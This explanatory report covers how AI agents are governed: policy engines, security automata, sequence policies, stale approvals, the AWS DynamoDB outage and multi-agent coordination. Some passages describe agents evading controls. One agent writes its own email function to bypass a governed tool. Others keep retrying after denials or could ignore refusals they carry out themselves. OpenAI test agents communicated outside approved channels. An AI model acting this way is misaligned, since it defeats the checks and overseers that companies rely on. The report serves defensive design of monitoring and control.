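Language models now often translate goals into rules, but a valid format is little evidence that a rule is correct. Demirel and colleagues gave 1,000 intents to a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Every template it produced had a valid format, but only 11.3% were fully correct. Most of the others left out a requirement, added one, or both. After training on 90,000 examples, the model got 98% right, though the test intents apparently came from the same synthetic collection as the training examples. A newer model in the later article also produced only valid templates, and 92.0% of them were correct. In *Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN* (2026), the baseline model made 16 errors in 500 cases, including some valid policies that did not match the user's intent. The framework's design reached 99.8% accuracy.

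Some errors come from how a request is worded. *LLM-Driven Intent-Based Privacy-Aware Orchestration Across the Cloud-Edge Continuum* (2026) describes a model that often satisfied only the first of several clauses. In our example, this error would keep the delay limit but drop the energy goal. When asked to keep health data in the EU, the model also invented a label, "eu_region", that no machine in the system had. Splitting the request into separate sentences or listing the permitted locations fixed such errors.

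Ahmed, Abbas and Choudhury (2026), in *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?*, tested ten small models on 716 requests to place a program on a suitable computer. The best configuration translated 87.9% of the valid requests without any error. The models did well when the request included a number and much worse when they had to look one up. For example, one model correctly identified the machine with the lowest memory use but copied its storage figure, 18%, instead of its memory figure, 34.27%. Such an error is difficult to spot because both figures are plausible. *Intent Engine* (2026), which used the same requests, also found that wrong or missing values were the hardest errors to remove.

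A translator should also refuse requests that make no sense. Of the 716 requests, 195 were ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete or impossible to support, and the best models rejected up to 191 of them. They had more trouble with requests to run a program both at the edge of the network and in the central cloud, which can be mistaken for a broad preference. Across all the models and prompts, 363 answers to contradictory requests included both halves of the contradiction. More often, a model translated the part it could interpret and silently dropped the rest.

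Ahmed and colleagues then reworded the requests without changing their meaning, by adding background, changing the order, or turning the request into a hasty list with typing errors. This made the best models reject invalid requests less often in 15 of 16 configurations, by up to 18.8 percentage points. The software might therefore accept a contradictory instruction that an operator types in a hurry during an outage, even if it would refuse the same instruction when carefully worded.

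## What is checked before an agent's action takes effect?

An online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. A customer writes that the headphones she bought for €80 arrived broken, and the agent decides to refund her. At this point it has only proposed an action, which has a type (a refund) and parameters (the order, the amount and the account to pay). In the system Oswal and Cadeddu describe, with an email as their example, such a proposal goes through these steps:

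1. The agent sends the proposal over a connection that proves its identity. Its credential expires within minutes and depends on facts it can't choose, such as where it runs, so it can't pose as another agent.
2. The governor checks whether an operator has switched the agent off.
3. It looks up the action type in the company's own catalogue. If nobody has defined refunds there, it refuses the action and records the attempt, so that an operator can decide whether to add them.
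4. The policy engine evaluates the type and the parameters against the policies.
5. The governor returns the verdict and writes it to a signed log. Each entry depends on the previous one, so anyone with an earlier copy can detect later changes.

The fourth step has to cover the parameters because, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out, a network rule that lets an agent reach the payment system doesn't limit which payments the agent makes. However, the engine doesn't need every parameter. It can evaluate a refund without the customer's complaint, but a rule that refuses unknown actions doesn't keep such details out of the engine.

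Oswal and Cadeddu's engine can only permit or deny. Kaptein and colleagues describe a third option between passing an action and blocking it, which they call steering. The governor pauses the task, and may give the agent a hint or ask a person for approval. For refunds, the shop might want four verdicts:

| Proposed refund | Policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| €80 to the card that paid | Refunds up to €100 may go ahead | Allow |
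| €95 to the card that paid | No refund may exceed the price | Modify: reduce to €80 |
| €80 for the same order again | Only one refund per order | Deny |
| €400 for another order | Refunds above €100 need approval | Ask a human |

If the governor reduces a refund, it should tell the agent. Otherwise, the agent might still promise the customer €95. Oswal and Cadeddu observe that an agent may keep retrying after a denial, while a person who gets an error message usually stops. Their system therefore keeps one record per type of unknown action. If it kept one per attempt, an agent stuck in a loop could fill the database.

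Asking a human works only if the human has time to think. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many agents together can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a hurried reviewer may approve everything. The shop's €100 threshold therefore also determines how many reviewers it needs. Any verdict can also become outdated before the money is transferred, which the next section covers.

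### What a checker can enforce

Suppose the shop has two rules: "Never refund an order twice" and "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets it." A checker that sees each action in advance can guarantee the first rule but not, in general, the second.

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Schneider models each monitor as a security automaton, a set of states with the steps that each state allows. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows every step. Reading a file moves it to a second state, which allows everything except sending. If the program then tries to send a message, the monitor stops it. The shop's first rule needs a similar automaton for each order, with a second state that allows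 no further refund.

Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which informally require that nothing bad ever happens. The second rule is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. If a run is the sequence of steps a program takes, the definitions are:

- Safety: every run that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair.
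- Liveness: every finite run has some continuation that satisfies the property.

Nothing the agent does later can repair a second refund for the same order, so the monitor has a specific action to block. A rule that a refund must eventually be paid is different, because an agent that hasn't paid after 30 days could still pay on day 31. No step definitely breaks the rule, and stopping the agent would only ensure that the customer never gets her money. In Schneider's similar example, a monitor can forbid a seller who has been paid to do anything except deliver, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing.

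A deadline helps only partly. "Pay within 14 days" is a safety property, since the rule is irreparably broken once day 14 passes without payment. But a monitor that can only stop the agent can't enforce it, because the deadline will pass even if the agent is stopped. Schneider notes that a limit counted in the program's own steps would be enforceable, since a stopped program takes no more steps. This explains why AgenticRei, the policy system in the previous section, could only raise an alert when an agent missed a deadline.

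Such a monitor also cannot check rules that compare several runs. For instance, a single run does not show whether the shop treats similar complaints alike, because that depends on how it handled other customers. Checking this requires monitoring many decisions together, which a later section covers.

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) asked what a monitor could enforce if it could change a program's actions as well as stop the program. A suppression automaton can drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add some, and an edit automaton can do both. The monitor must ensure that the resulting actions always obey the rule, and it must preserve the meaning of any run that already obeyed it. Without the second requirement, a monitor could enforce any rule by never letting the program do anything.

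In their example, a customer at a market must pay for every apple taken. If the customer takes apples before paying, the edit automaton holds that action back. If the customer then pays, it releases both actions together. If the customer does something else, it issues a warning and cancels the purchase. The shop's governor could similarly hold back a refund until the agent has registered the return of the headphones.

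An edit automaton can hold back a program's actions until the sequence as a whole obeys the rule, then release them. Ligatti and colleagues proved that it can enforce any property this way if every run eventually ends. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker extended the analysis to programs that may run forever and proved that edit automata can then enforce every reasonable safety property and some liveness properties.

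These results are of limited use for agents, because a monitor can hold back an action only if the program can continue without its result. Language-model agents usually read the result of one tool call before choosing the next. If the governor withheld an order lookup, for example, the agent would lack the order details it needs to continue. Ligatti and colleagues found that even an edit automaton can enforce only safety properties on such programs, if it must let each valid action through before seeing the next and the program may attempt any sequence of actions.

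Insertion could still help with overdue refunds, since the governor could pay them itself on day 14. It would need the correct amount for each refund and access to the payment system. It would also be doing part of the agent's job, and its own mistakes would cost the shop money.

### Harmless steps in a harmful order

Suppose a fraudster writes to the shop in a customer's name and asks the agent to update the bank account on file. A few messages later, the fraudster asks for a refund to that account. Both actions are routine, so a checker that looks at them separately would allow both. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a confidential database and then emails someone outside the company. Ordinary permissions don't prevent a leak here, because an agent that is allowed to do both can email the data out.

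They propose writing policies over the agent's whole execution path, which is the sequence of steps it has taken so far. Each policy j is a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The check takes four inputs: the agent A, its first i steps Pᵢ, the proposed action s\*, and the shared record Σ. It returns the probability that s\* would violate the policy. Ordinary access permissions are a special case that uses only A and the type of action.

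One example policy is meant to prevent data leaks. Each source of data has a sensitivity label, from 0 up to a fixed maximum. If the agent proposes to send data outside the company, the policy gives the action a score equal to the highest sensitivity the agent has encountered so far, divided by the maximum. Any other action scores 0. Suppose the maximum is 5, an order record has sensitivity 2, and a customer's note about an allergic reaction has sensitivity 4. An email to an outside courier scores 2/5 = 0.4 if the agent has read only the order, and 4/5 = 0.8 if it has also read the note. The policy doesn't examine the email's contents, so even "Please collect the parcel on Monday" scores 0.8 once the agent has read the note.

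The engine can store a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps, and whether a human has approved anything, so it doesn't need to reread the whole path at every step. These values act like the state of a security automaton, and policies that return only 0 or 1 can work just like such an automaton.

Another of the worked policies blocks external actions by high-risk agents unless the path includes a human approval. As written, any earlier approval satisfies it, so if someone approved a €120 refund at step 3, the agent could pay €4,000 at step 30 without asking again. To prevent this, the engine would have to store what the person approved, and perhaps how long the approval lasts.

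To combine several policies, Kaptein and colleagues calculate the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

With scores of 0.8 and 0.2, v is 1 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.84. The company decides which values of v lead to passing, steering or blocking. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can together trigger a block. For example, ten policies that each return 0.1 give v = 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The formula also assumes that violations of different policies are independent. If all ten scores reflect the same suspicious fact, the true probability of any violation could be as low as 0.1.

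This means little unless the scores are real probabilities. In the product Kaptein and colleagues use as their illustration, from the company Kyvvu, the scores currently indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has calibrated them against actual violations. The same problem affects their proposed risk budget, which limits the expected number of tasks that end in a violation. The budget also uses only the score at a task's last step, so it can miss risk from earlier steps. Suppose the leak policy is the only one. If the agent sends a risky email, which scores 0.8, and then closes the complaint, which scores 0, the task adds nothing to the total.

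The proposal includes no experiments, so it doesn't show how many harmful sequences such policies would catch or how much useful work they would stop. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that companies first run a new policy in a mode that only records what it would have done. The shop could then see how many legitimate refunds a new rule would have blocked.

### A test on synthetic scenarios

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, do report results for a system that checks sequences. They worked on it at the bank Barclays, and it has six components:

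- A risk index rates each agent on 12 criteria, such as how freely it can change its goals, with 0 to 3 points for each. An agent with 24 of the 36 points scores 0.67, which puts it in the third of four tiers. Higher tiers get closer supervision.
- A telemetry format records tool calls and messages, but also internal events such as a new plan or a changed goal.
- Continuous authorisation reconsiders an agent's permissions when its goal or situation changes.
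- A conformance engine checks sequences of events with automata much like Schneider's.
- Drift detection compares an agent's behaviour with what is normal for the same goal.
- Graduated containment restricts an agent in stages, a topic for a later section.

In one example, the conformance engine detects a bank transfer and waits up to 60 seconds for a manager's approval. If none arrives, it reports a violation. This prevents an unapproved payment only if something holds the transfer during that time. Otherwise, the engine reports the violation a minute after the agent has made the payment.

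Wang and colleagues tested MI9 on 1,033 synthetic scenarios from industries such as finance and pharmaceuticals. They compared it with Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose policy engine, paired with either OpenTelemetry, a monitoring standard, or LangSmith, a service for tracing agents.

| | MI9 | With OpenTelemetry | With LangSmith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected | 99.8% | 94.0% | 68.5% |
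| Violations with an early warning | 67.2% | 34.1% | 10.7% |
| Attempted violations blocked | 57.8% | 11.6% | 2.0% |

The blocking rate in the last row matters most for a check that is supposed to act in advance. MI9 detected nearly every violation but blocked little more than half of the attempts.

Its false-alarm rate is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues report it as 0.0121 in a row labelled as percentages, which could mean 0.0121% or 1.21%. They also divided false alarms by all alarms, whereas a false-positive rate normally divides them by the number of harmless cases. The shop would need the normal rate to estimate how many honest refunds the system would interrupt.

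A larger problem is that language models produced almost everything in the test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the governance logs, and Flash calculated the scores from them. MI9's rules are meant to run as ordinary software, but the results may largely reflect a language model's predictions of how that software would perform. The scenarios also followed MI9's telemetry format, including internal events that the other two systems did not receive. Only nine of the 1,033 scenarios involved privilege escalation, where an agent gains more authority than it should have, although this is one of the main risks MI9 is designed to control.

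Synthetic scenarios can reveal gaps in a design and include rare attacks that a company might wait years to see, but they can't show how often violations happen in real use, or how well the system works when logs are incomplete and attackers adapt to it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs tests in live systems and against deliberate attacks.

In simulated robot trials by Qin and colleagues, their system's checks before an action were no better than those of the other governance methods tested. Once an action was under way, their system detected 61.3% of the problems that arose, while the other methods detected none. If this holds outside the simulation, a company may gain more from adding checks during execution than from replacing one good advance check with another.

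### Cedar and Microsoft's toolkit

Companies can use an existing policy engine instead of building their own. For example, they can run the engine for Cedar, Amazon's open-source policy language, inside their own gateways. Oswal and Cadeddu use Cedar to evaluate policies in their system, which is running in a small number of private pilots. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, also open source, connects to common agent frameworks and checks an agent's tool calls against policies before the calls run.

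In Oswal and Cadeddu's system, the wait for a verdict includes a trip across the network, a policy evaluation and an entry in permanent storage. Signing the log adds further delay because each entry depends on the one before, so requests have to queue. The governor can return its verdict first and sign the entry shortly afterwards, but until it does, someone could alter the record unnoticed, and the action may already have happened.

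Oswal and Cadeddu also report that a governed agent needs several times as much code as an ungoverned one, though most of it can be reused for the next agent. They think simpler checks inside the agent's own program are enough if its possible actions are few and fixed, it deals with no outside parties, and nobody else will need proof of what it did. A complaints agent that pays refunds to the public doesn't meet these conditions.

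### Actions that bypass the check

Even a good refund policy fails if the agent can pay a refund without going through the check. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every relevant action pass through the check. Schneider explains why this is difficult even for a rule as simple as "no sending after reading". A system may offer many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the rule works only if its definition of sending includes them all. Similarly, the shop's agent might be able to issue a voucher, cancel an invoice or change an order's price to zero, all of which give the customer money or goods without triggering a policy on refunds.

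Agents that write code are especially hard to check. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that avoids the email tool the governor controls by writing its own function for sending email. Even when the governor detects that an agent is running a script, it may treat the script as a single step and miss a forbidden action inside. Kaptein and colleagues recommend preventing high-risk agents from running code, or confining the code to a sandbox, a closed environment that can expose each operation to the governor separately.

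It also matters who carries out the verdict. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary compliance, where the agent could skip the call to the policy engine, from enforced compliance, where no action can happen without that call. In Oswal and Cadeddu's example, the agent asks for permission and then carries out the verdict itself. That is safe only if something else stops an agent that ignores a refusal. The shop could keep the password for the payment system at the gateway, so that the agent cannot pay a refund itself.

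Agents can also find routes that nobody intended. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing communicated with one another outside the channels it had approved.

Anyone in a company with access to a model can create an agent, so some agents may never contact the governor. Oswal and Cadeddu propose looking for disagreements between sources such as program code, lists of running software and issued credentials. A running program that has valid credentials but appears in no known code is much more worrying than an agent that exists in code but never runs, which is harmless. They have built a tool that searches for agents, but it is not yet part of their running system.

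A check can stop working without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu report that a component meant to verify their log verified nothing for fifty days but still reported that it was ready. It treated the absence of errors as a sign that all was well, but a component that does nothing produces no errors. A positive test would be more reliable. For example, the shop could have a test agent request a forbidden refund every day, then confirm that the governor denied it and that no money left the account.

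## How does a permission stay valid until the action happens?

A governor can reach the right verdict and still let a policy be violated, because time passes between the verdict and the action. Suppose a team's agents may spend 10 credits a day and have already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. The governor checks the first request, finds that 9 + 1 is within the limit, and allows it. Before that transfer goes through, the governor checks the second request against the same total of 9 and allows it too. Both transfers then go through, and the team has spent 11 credits.

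*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) uses this example to explain stale authorisation, acting on a permission after the facts that justified it have changed. Each verdict was correct when it was made. Software that only looks for two agents changing the same record could miss the problem, because the transfers come from different accounts. They conflict only through the policy state, which here is the team's total spending. Each transfer changes that total after the other's check has read it.

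The gap grows when a person has to approve the action. If a manager takes an hour to approve a purchase, another agent may spend the last credit in the meantime. Peng and Wu call the result a stale approval. Someone may also withdraw an approval before the agent uses it. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reports that two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, execute approved calls without rechecking the approval or the outside facts. He proposes that an action should take effect only if at least one complete and current justification covers exactly that action at that moment. If two managers each had the authority to approve a deployment and both approved it, one could withdraw their approval without blocking it.

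### Policy-state serialisability

Database researchers call overlapping operations serialisable if their result matches what would have happened had they run one after another in some order. Peng and Wu apply this idea to policies. A run satisfies policy-state serialisability if its finished operations can be put in an order that meets these conditions:

1. An operation that finished before another began also comes before it in the order.
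2. Each verdict is the one the policies would give immediately before the operation's place in the order.
3. Each allowed operation takes effect at its place, and a denied operation has no effect.
4. The order produces the same effects and the same final policy state as the actual run.

In the example, whichever transfer comes first raises the total from 9 to 10, so the policy would deny the other. No order allows both, so the run that ended at 11 fails the test. Under the definition, either agent's transfer can be the one approved, since the definition concerns only whether the verdicts were valid. The first condition matters for audits because, without it, a company could justify an afternoon transfer by the amount the team had spent that morning.

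### Locks, transactions, rechecks and reservations

The simplest remedy is one global lock, which lets only one governed operation run at a time. The first agent takes the lock, the engine checks the total, the transfer goes through, and the agent releases the lock. The engine then checks the second agent's request against the new total of 10 and denies it. This is correct, but agents in other teams also have to wait, even though they use different budgets. If a manager has to approve the transfer, every other governed operation in the company waits until the manager responds.

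A transaction is a group of database steps that either all happen or all fail. A scoped transaction protects only the facts the operation depends on. Here, it reads the team's total, evaluates the policy, makes the transfer and updates the total, while a lock keeps other operations from using that team's budget. Agents with other budgets can keep working.

Someone must identify all the facts to protect, including those that only the policy reads. A programmer can do this by hand for one rule, but the rule then becomes part of the program code, where policy authors can't easily change it. MasuGate, Peng and Wu's prototype governor, instead combines the policies with declarations from each tool's maintainers stating which facts an action reads or changes. Five sample policy changes required, in total, changing 18 lines in the policies and 4 in trusted program code with MasuGate, compared with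 22 lines of trusted code in the handwritten version.

Peng and Wu prove that such scoped protection guarantees policy-state serialisability if the declarations are complete and every change to the policy state goes through the governor. An accountant who corrects the team's total directly in the database would break the second assumption.

With rechecking at commit, the governor evaluates the policy again when the action is about to take effect, so it doesn't have to hold a lock while an agent works or a manager decides. The recheck and the action must form one indivisible step; otherwise a shorter gap remains between them. This keeps the budget safe but can waste work. A manager might spend an hour deciding to approve a purchase that the recheck then refuses because another agent has spent the money.

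A reservation sets the money aside in advance. The governor then allows a request only if

spent + reserved + requested ≤ limit

The first request passes because 9 + 0 + 1 = 10, and the governor reserves 1 credit. The second fails because 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. If the manager approves the first transfer, the reserved credit is spent. If the manager refuses, the credit becomes available again, but the second agent's request has already failed. A reservation also needs an expiry date, or a crashed agent could tie up money indefinitely.

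Reservations work for things that can be counted, such as money or stock, but a risk score can't be set aside. For facts like these, MasuGate can place a hold, which makes any operation that depends on them wait until the manager has decided.

These remedies are harder to apply when the governor doesn't control the system where the action happens. A company can't lock its bank's database, for example. Peng and Wu suggest reserving the money, recording the intended payment, and sending it with a unique identifier so the bank doesn't pay twice if the request is repeated. The governor would then settle or release the reservation according to the outcome. Peng and Wu haven't built or tested this part. Santos-Grueiro proposes a related method for when the approval and the resource have different owners. The approval service issues an expiring reservation for the exact action, and the resource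 uses it up in the same step as the write.

### Tests of MasuGate

Peng and Wu first had 256 transfers compete for a budget with room for only 50. Simply checking the budget before each transfer let an average of 79.4 through over five runs. Cedar, the policy language discussed earlier, did no better, with 80.8. In this set-up, the calling program passed the current total to Cedar with each request, so Cedar could not prevent the total from changing afterwards. The global lock, the handwritten transactions and MasuGate each let exactly 50 through.

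A second test measured speed, with 512 transfers spread over 16 budgets. When the protected step contained no extra work, MasuGate was about 13% slower than the global lock. When each operation took an extra 10 milliseconds, MasuGate completed 86.4 operations per second and the global lock 52.7, because MasuGate let transfers from different budgets run at the same time. Handwritten transactions were slightly faster than MasuGate. If all the transfers had used one budget, a scoped lock would have had little advantage over a global one, since every transfer would have needed the same lock.

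The test of human approval shows a sharper trade-off. One transfer in ten had to wait a second for approval while other transfers competed for the same budget. Peng and Wu recorded how many approvals became invalid during the wait and how many unrelated transfers went through in that second:

| Method | Approvals lost | Unrelated transfers completed, 16 teams | Unrelated transfers completed, 64 teams |
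|---|---|---|---|
| Global lock held during the wait | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Global lock released, then a recheck | 100% | 89.5% | 13.9% |
| MasuGate with a recheck | 100% | 75.0% | 18.0% |
| MasuGate with a hold | 0% | 39.1% | 7.5% |
| MasuGate with reservations | 0% | 56.2% | 12.4% |

Rechecking lost every approval because competing transfers used the money first. A company whose teams seldom come close to their limits would lose far fewer approvals. Reservations kept every approval, but fewer unrelated transfers went through at the same time. Peng and Wu attribute this drop to queues and database overhead in the prototype, so a better implementation might reduce it. With eight teams or fewer, every method except holding a lock during the wait completed all the unrelated transfers.

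The last test simulated procurement. In each run, 256 workflows chose items and checked daily agent costs, team budgets, stock and approvals before placing their orders. Peng and Wu compared MasuGate with Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit and with Omnigent, another governance toolkit:

| System | Orders completed | Valid orders | Approvals lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Governance Toolkit | 71.6 | 59.0 | 2.6 of 14.2 |
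| Omnigent | 107.6 | 66.2 | 19.2 of 20.8 |
| MasuGate with a recheck | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 of 4.4 |
| MasuGate with reservations | 70.6 | 70.6 | 0 of 13.8 |

Microsoft's toolkit prevented every overrun of the daily cost limit because its built-in cost control checks and charges the cost in one step. The invalid orders it allowed exceeded team budgets or available stock, which Peng and Wu had it check before a separate database write. The comparison therefore shows the weakness of separating the check from the write, and the toolkit might do better with a different connection to the database.

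The workload was scripted and used no language model. It simulated an agent's reasoning with a fixed delay of 50 milliseconds and a manager's with a fixed delay of one second. Some budgets started almost empty so that conflicts would occur. The results are good evidence that MasuGate stops stale authorisation when it arises, but they can't show how often it would arise among a company's real agents.

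### Which changes should stop an action

A recheck at commit can be too strict. Suppose the team has spent 5 of its 10 credits when an agent asks to transfer 1, and another agent spends 1 before the transfer happens. The transfer still fits the budget, but a recheck that requires the total to be unchanged would reject it.

A version check would block the transfer. Each record has a number that rises with every change, and the action goes ahead only if that number hasn't changed since the agent read the record. A condition check would let the transfer through because it rechecks the policy's requirement, here that the total plus 1 is at most 10.

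Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared the version check and the condition check on 16 operations, such as deleting files and granting access rights. They made a change just before the action, the worst possible moment. When the change was harmless, the version check still blocked 80% of the actions, while the condition check blocked none. Neither check let an unsafe action through as long as the list of conditions was complete.

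A further test covered five dangers that weren't on the list, such as an approval that expires before an agent grants an access right. The condition check missed all five. The version check stopped three, because those three changed the record it monitors. A company might therefore prefer version checks for rare actions that are hard to undo, and condition checks for busy records where needless refusals would be disruptive.

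The governor should take the version number from its own log of what the agent read. When Zheng and colleagues used numbers that language models had written into their proposals, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe actions. One small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a wrong number in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version. When they used numbers the governor had stored, there were no unsafe actions. The models were all small, and some copied the numbers almost perfectly, so a stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but storing the number is still a simple way to rule them out.

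Where the check takes place also matters. Zheng and colleagues tested a check that ran just before the write, but as a separate step. When they forced a change between the two steps, unsafe actions followed in 45.5% of trials, the same rate as with no check. When changes came at random times, the rate with the check was at most 0.2%, so ordinary testing could easily miss the fault.

Authorisation from a separate service has the same weakness. It led to unsafe actions in 9.1% of the forced trials, when someone revoked the permission after the service had confirmed it. Oswal and Cadeddu's design from the previous section, where the agent gets a verdict and then acts on it, seems to need an extra safeguard against this. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the system carrying out the write should validate the authorisation itself.

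Zheng and colleagues also measured how often agents retry after a refusal. The models retried an unsafe action in 48.2% of cases when the governor reported only that the version had changed and supplied a possibly outdated copy of the record. The rate was 1.6% when the governor named the failed condition and gave the current value. The governor still has to block the remaining retries.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

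A rare gap between a check and a write caused a large outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a fault in the automated software that maintains domain name system (DNS) entries, which computers use to find a service's network address. The fault cut off access to DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region.

A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces plans that specify which machines should receive traffic for each DynamoDB address. Three programs called DNS Enactors, each in a separate zone of the region, apply the plans independently so that one can continue if another fails. They are agents in the broad sense used here, though they don't use language models. An Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, this happened:

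1. One Enactor began to apply a plan but met unusually long delays and had to retry several addresses.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every address.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its original check, replaced the newer plan for the main regional address with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up process deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied, including the old plan now in use.
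5. The main address no longer pointed to any machine, and the system was in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan.

Engineers had to repair the entry by hand. Customers couldn't connect through the main address for almost three hours, and problems in other AWS services lasted into the following afternoon.

A version check at the moment of the write would have prevented the overwrite. AWS already used a transaction for each address, so two Enactors couldn't leave an address with a mixture of their plans. But the check that a plan was new happened before the transaction, so the transaction could succeed and still install an old plan.

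A fencing token, a number that rises each time a worker receives permission to act, would have worked in much the same way. The system receiving the writes rejects any write whose token is lower than the highest it has accepted. If the delayed Enactor had held token 7 and the second Enactor token 8, the address system would have rejected the delayed write.

A lease is a permission that expires unless the holder renews it, so it could have limited how long the delayed Enactor relied on its original check. Leases are less reliable on their own, though, because a program can confirm that its lease is valid, stall for a minute, and then write after the lease has expired. A fencing token guards against these late writes. Giving only one Enactor a lease at a time would also have reduced the independence that AWS wanted.

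The deletion needed its own check, made in the same step, that no address was using the plan. With that check, the old plan would have stayed in place. It was out of date, but customers would probably have been better off with it than with no plan at all. None of these remedies would have repaired the address once it was empty. Repairing it requires a separate recovery procedure.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide after the outage. It said that before re-enabling them, it would fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans, but the summary does not describe how.

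The outage also exposed a weakness of leases. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, uses leases to keep track of its physical servers. Renewing them depended on DynamoDB, so many expired during the outage. When DynamoDB recovered, EC2's management system tried to renew so many leases that attempts timed out before they finished, which added more attempts to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system. A governor that gives thousands of agents short leases could face the same problem after an outage.

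### When agents take minutes to think

Databases can often tolerate locks and retries because their operations take milliseconds, but language-model agents may spend minutes on a task and read hundreds of files. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how locks and retries perform with such long tasks, using ten workloads where agents competed for shared resources.

When agents locked everything they read or changed until they had finished, they were only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another. They also averaged 0.81 deadlocks per trial. In a deadlock, each agent waits for something that another has locked, so none can continue. When agents worked without locks and started again if a final check found a conflict, they ran at 0.93 times the speed of agents working in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. With no coordination,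 agents were fast but passed only 13% of trials.

Lyu and colleagues' own system, CoAgent, lets agents keep working and notifies them when a fact they have read changes. Each notified agent's language model then decides whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that depended on the old fact. Each tool must also register a way to undo a change, so the system can reverse changes made in the wrong order. CoAgent ran 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn, used 1.15 times as many tokens, and came within 5% of their correctness.

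This relies on the agent to judge correctly. In 5% of trials, one inexpensive model misjudged whether a notification was relevant. That may be acceptable for document edits, which are easy to reverse. For the team's last credit, a strict check by the governor is safer, and it only needs to lock the budget during the transfer.

### When agents need no coordination

Some rules hold however the agents' actions overlap. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) worked out which ones do. In their model, each agent starts with an identical copy of the data and works on it separately, and the system later merges the copies. The agents can maintain an invariant, a rule that must always hold, without coordination if merging any two valid copies they could reach always gives another valid copy. A copy is valid if it satisfies the invariant.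 They proved that this condition, which they call invariant confluence, is sufficient and necessary. If it fails, no system can keep the invariant, let every agent proceed independently, and bring all the copies together.

Suppose two agents each hold a copy of a counter that reads 9, and each adds 1. Both copies now read 10, and the merged counter, which includes both additions, reads 11. If the counter records completed orders and must never fall below 9, the invariant holds, as it would after any number of additions. If it records spending and has a limit of 10, each copy is within the limit but the merged total exceeds it, so the agents need to coordinate their additions. With stock, agents can safely add items without coordination, but they need to coordinate sales because they might otherwise sell the last item twice.

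Coordination slows a system when many operations depend on the same data. Bailis and colleagues calculated that if each operation needed agreement between servers in Virginia and Oregon, the delay would limit the system to about 12 such operations per second. That would be enough for three purchasing agents, but not for thousands of agents that each act several times a second.

Avoiding needless coordination can therefore greatly increase throughput. In a standard test that simulates a wholesale supplier, ten of the twelve invariants required no coordination. Bailis and colleagues confined coordination to assigning order numbers in sequence, and their prototype processed over 12.7 million orders per second on 200 servers, 25 times the previous best result. Their method protects only the invariants that someone has written down, so they advise anyone who can't list them all to use ordinary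 serialisable transactions.

Sometimes a small change to a rule removes the need for coordination. Two agents that each choose an order number may pick the same one, but this can't happen if each has its own range of numbers. Similarly, if the three purchasing agents from the first section split the remaining €10,000 in advance, each can spend up to €3,333 without consulting the others. But then none can place its €6,000 order, even though the budget could cover one. Fixed shares work better when orders are small compared with each share.

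Anthropic asked 45 agents with a shared forum to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and compared them with agents that searched separately. This task divides up easily. One agent's discovery seldom invalidates another's, so the list of flaws can grow much like the counter of completed orders. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, but the group used about four times as many tokens and found about half its flaws in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, they found a similar number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so using both methods could still be worthwhile.

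Building software together is harder because one agent's code has to work with another's. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, using five of its models. Agents submitted changes as pull requests, which are proposals to merge new code into the shared version. As the groups grew, the agents merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steepest for the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but the agents merged few of them. Many conflicted with one another, and the agents abandoned them.

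Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but mainly because their agents rarely worked on the same files. Anthropic measured code sharing by how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents, giving more weight to the files where the agent had written most. Only Sonnet 5 scored relatively high on this measure and also merged a high share of its pull requests. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. All the games were poor, so the figures measure how well the agents combined their work rather than its quality.

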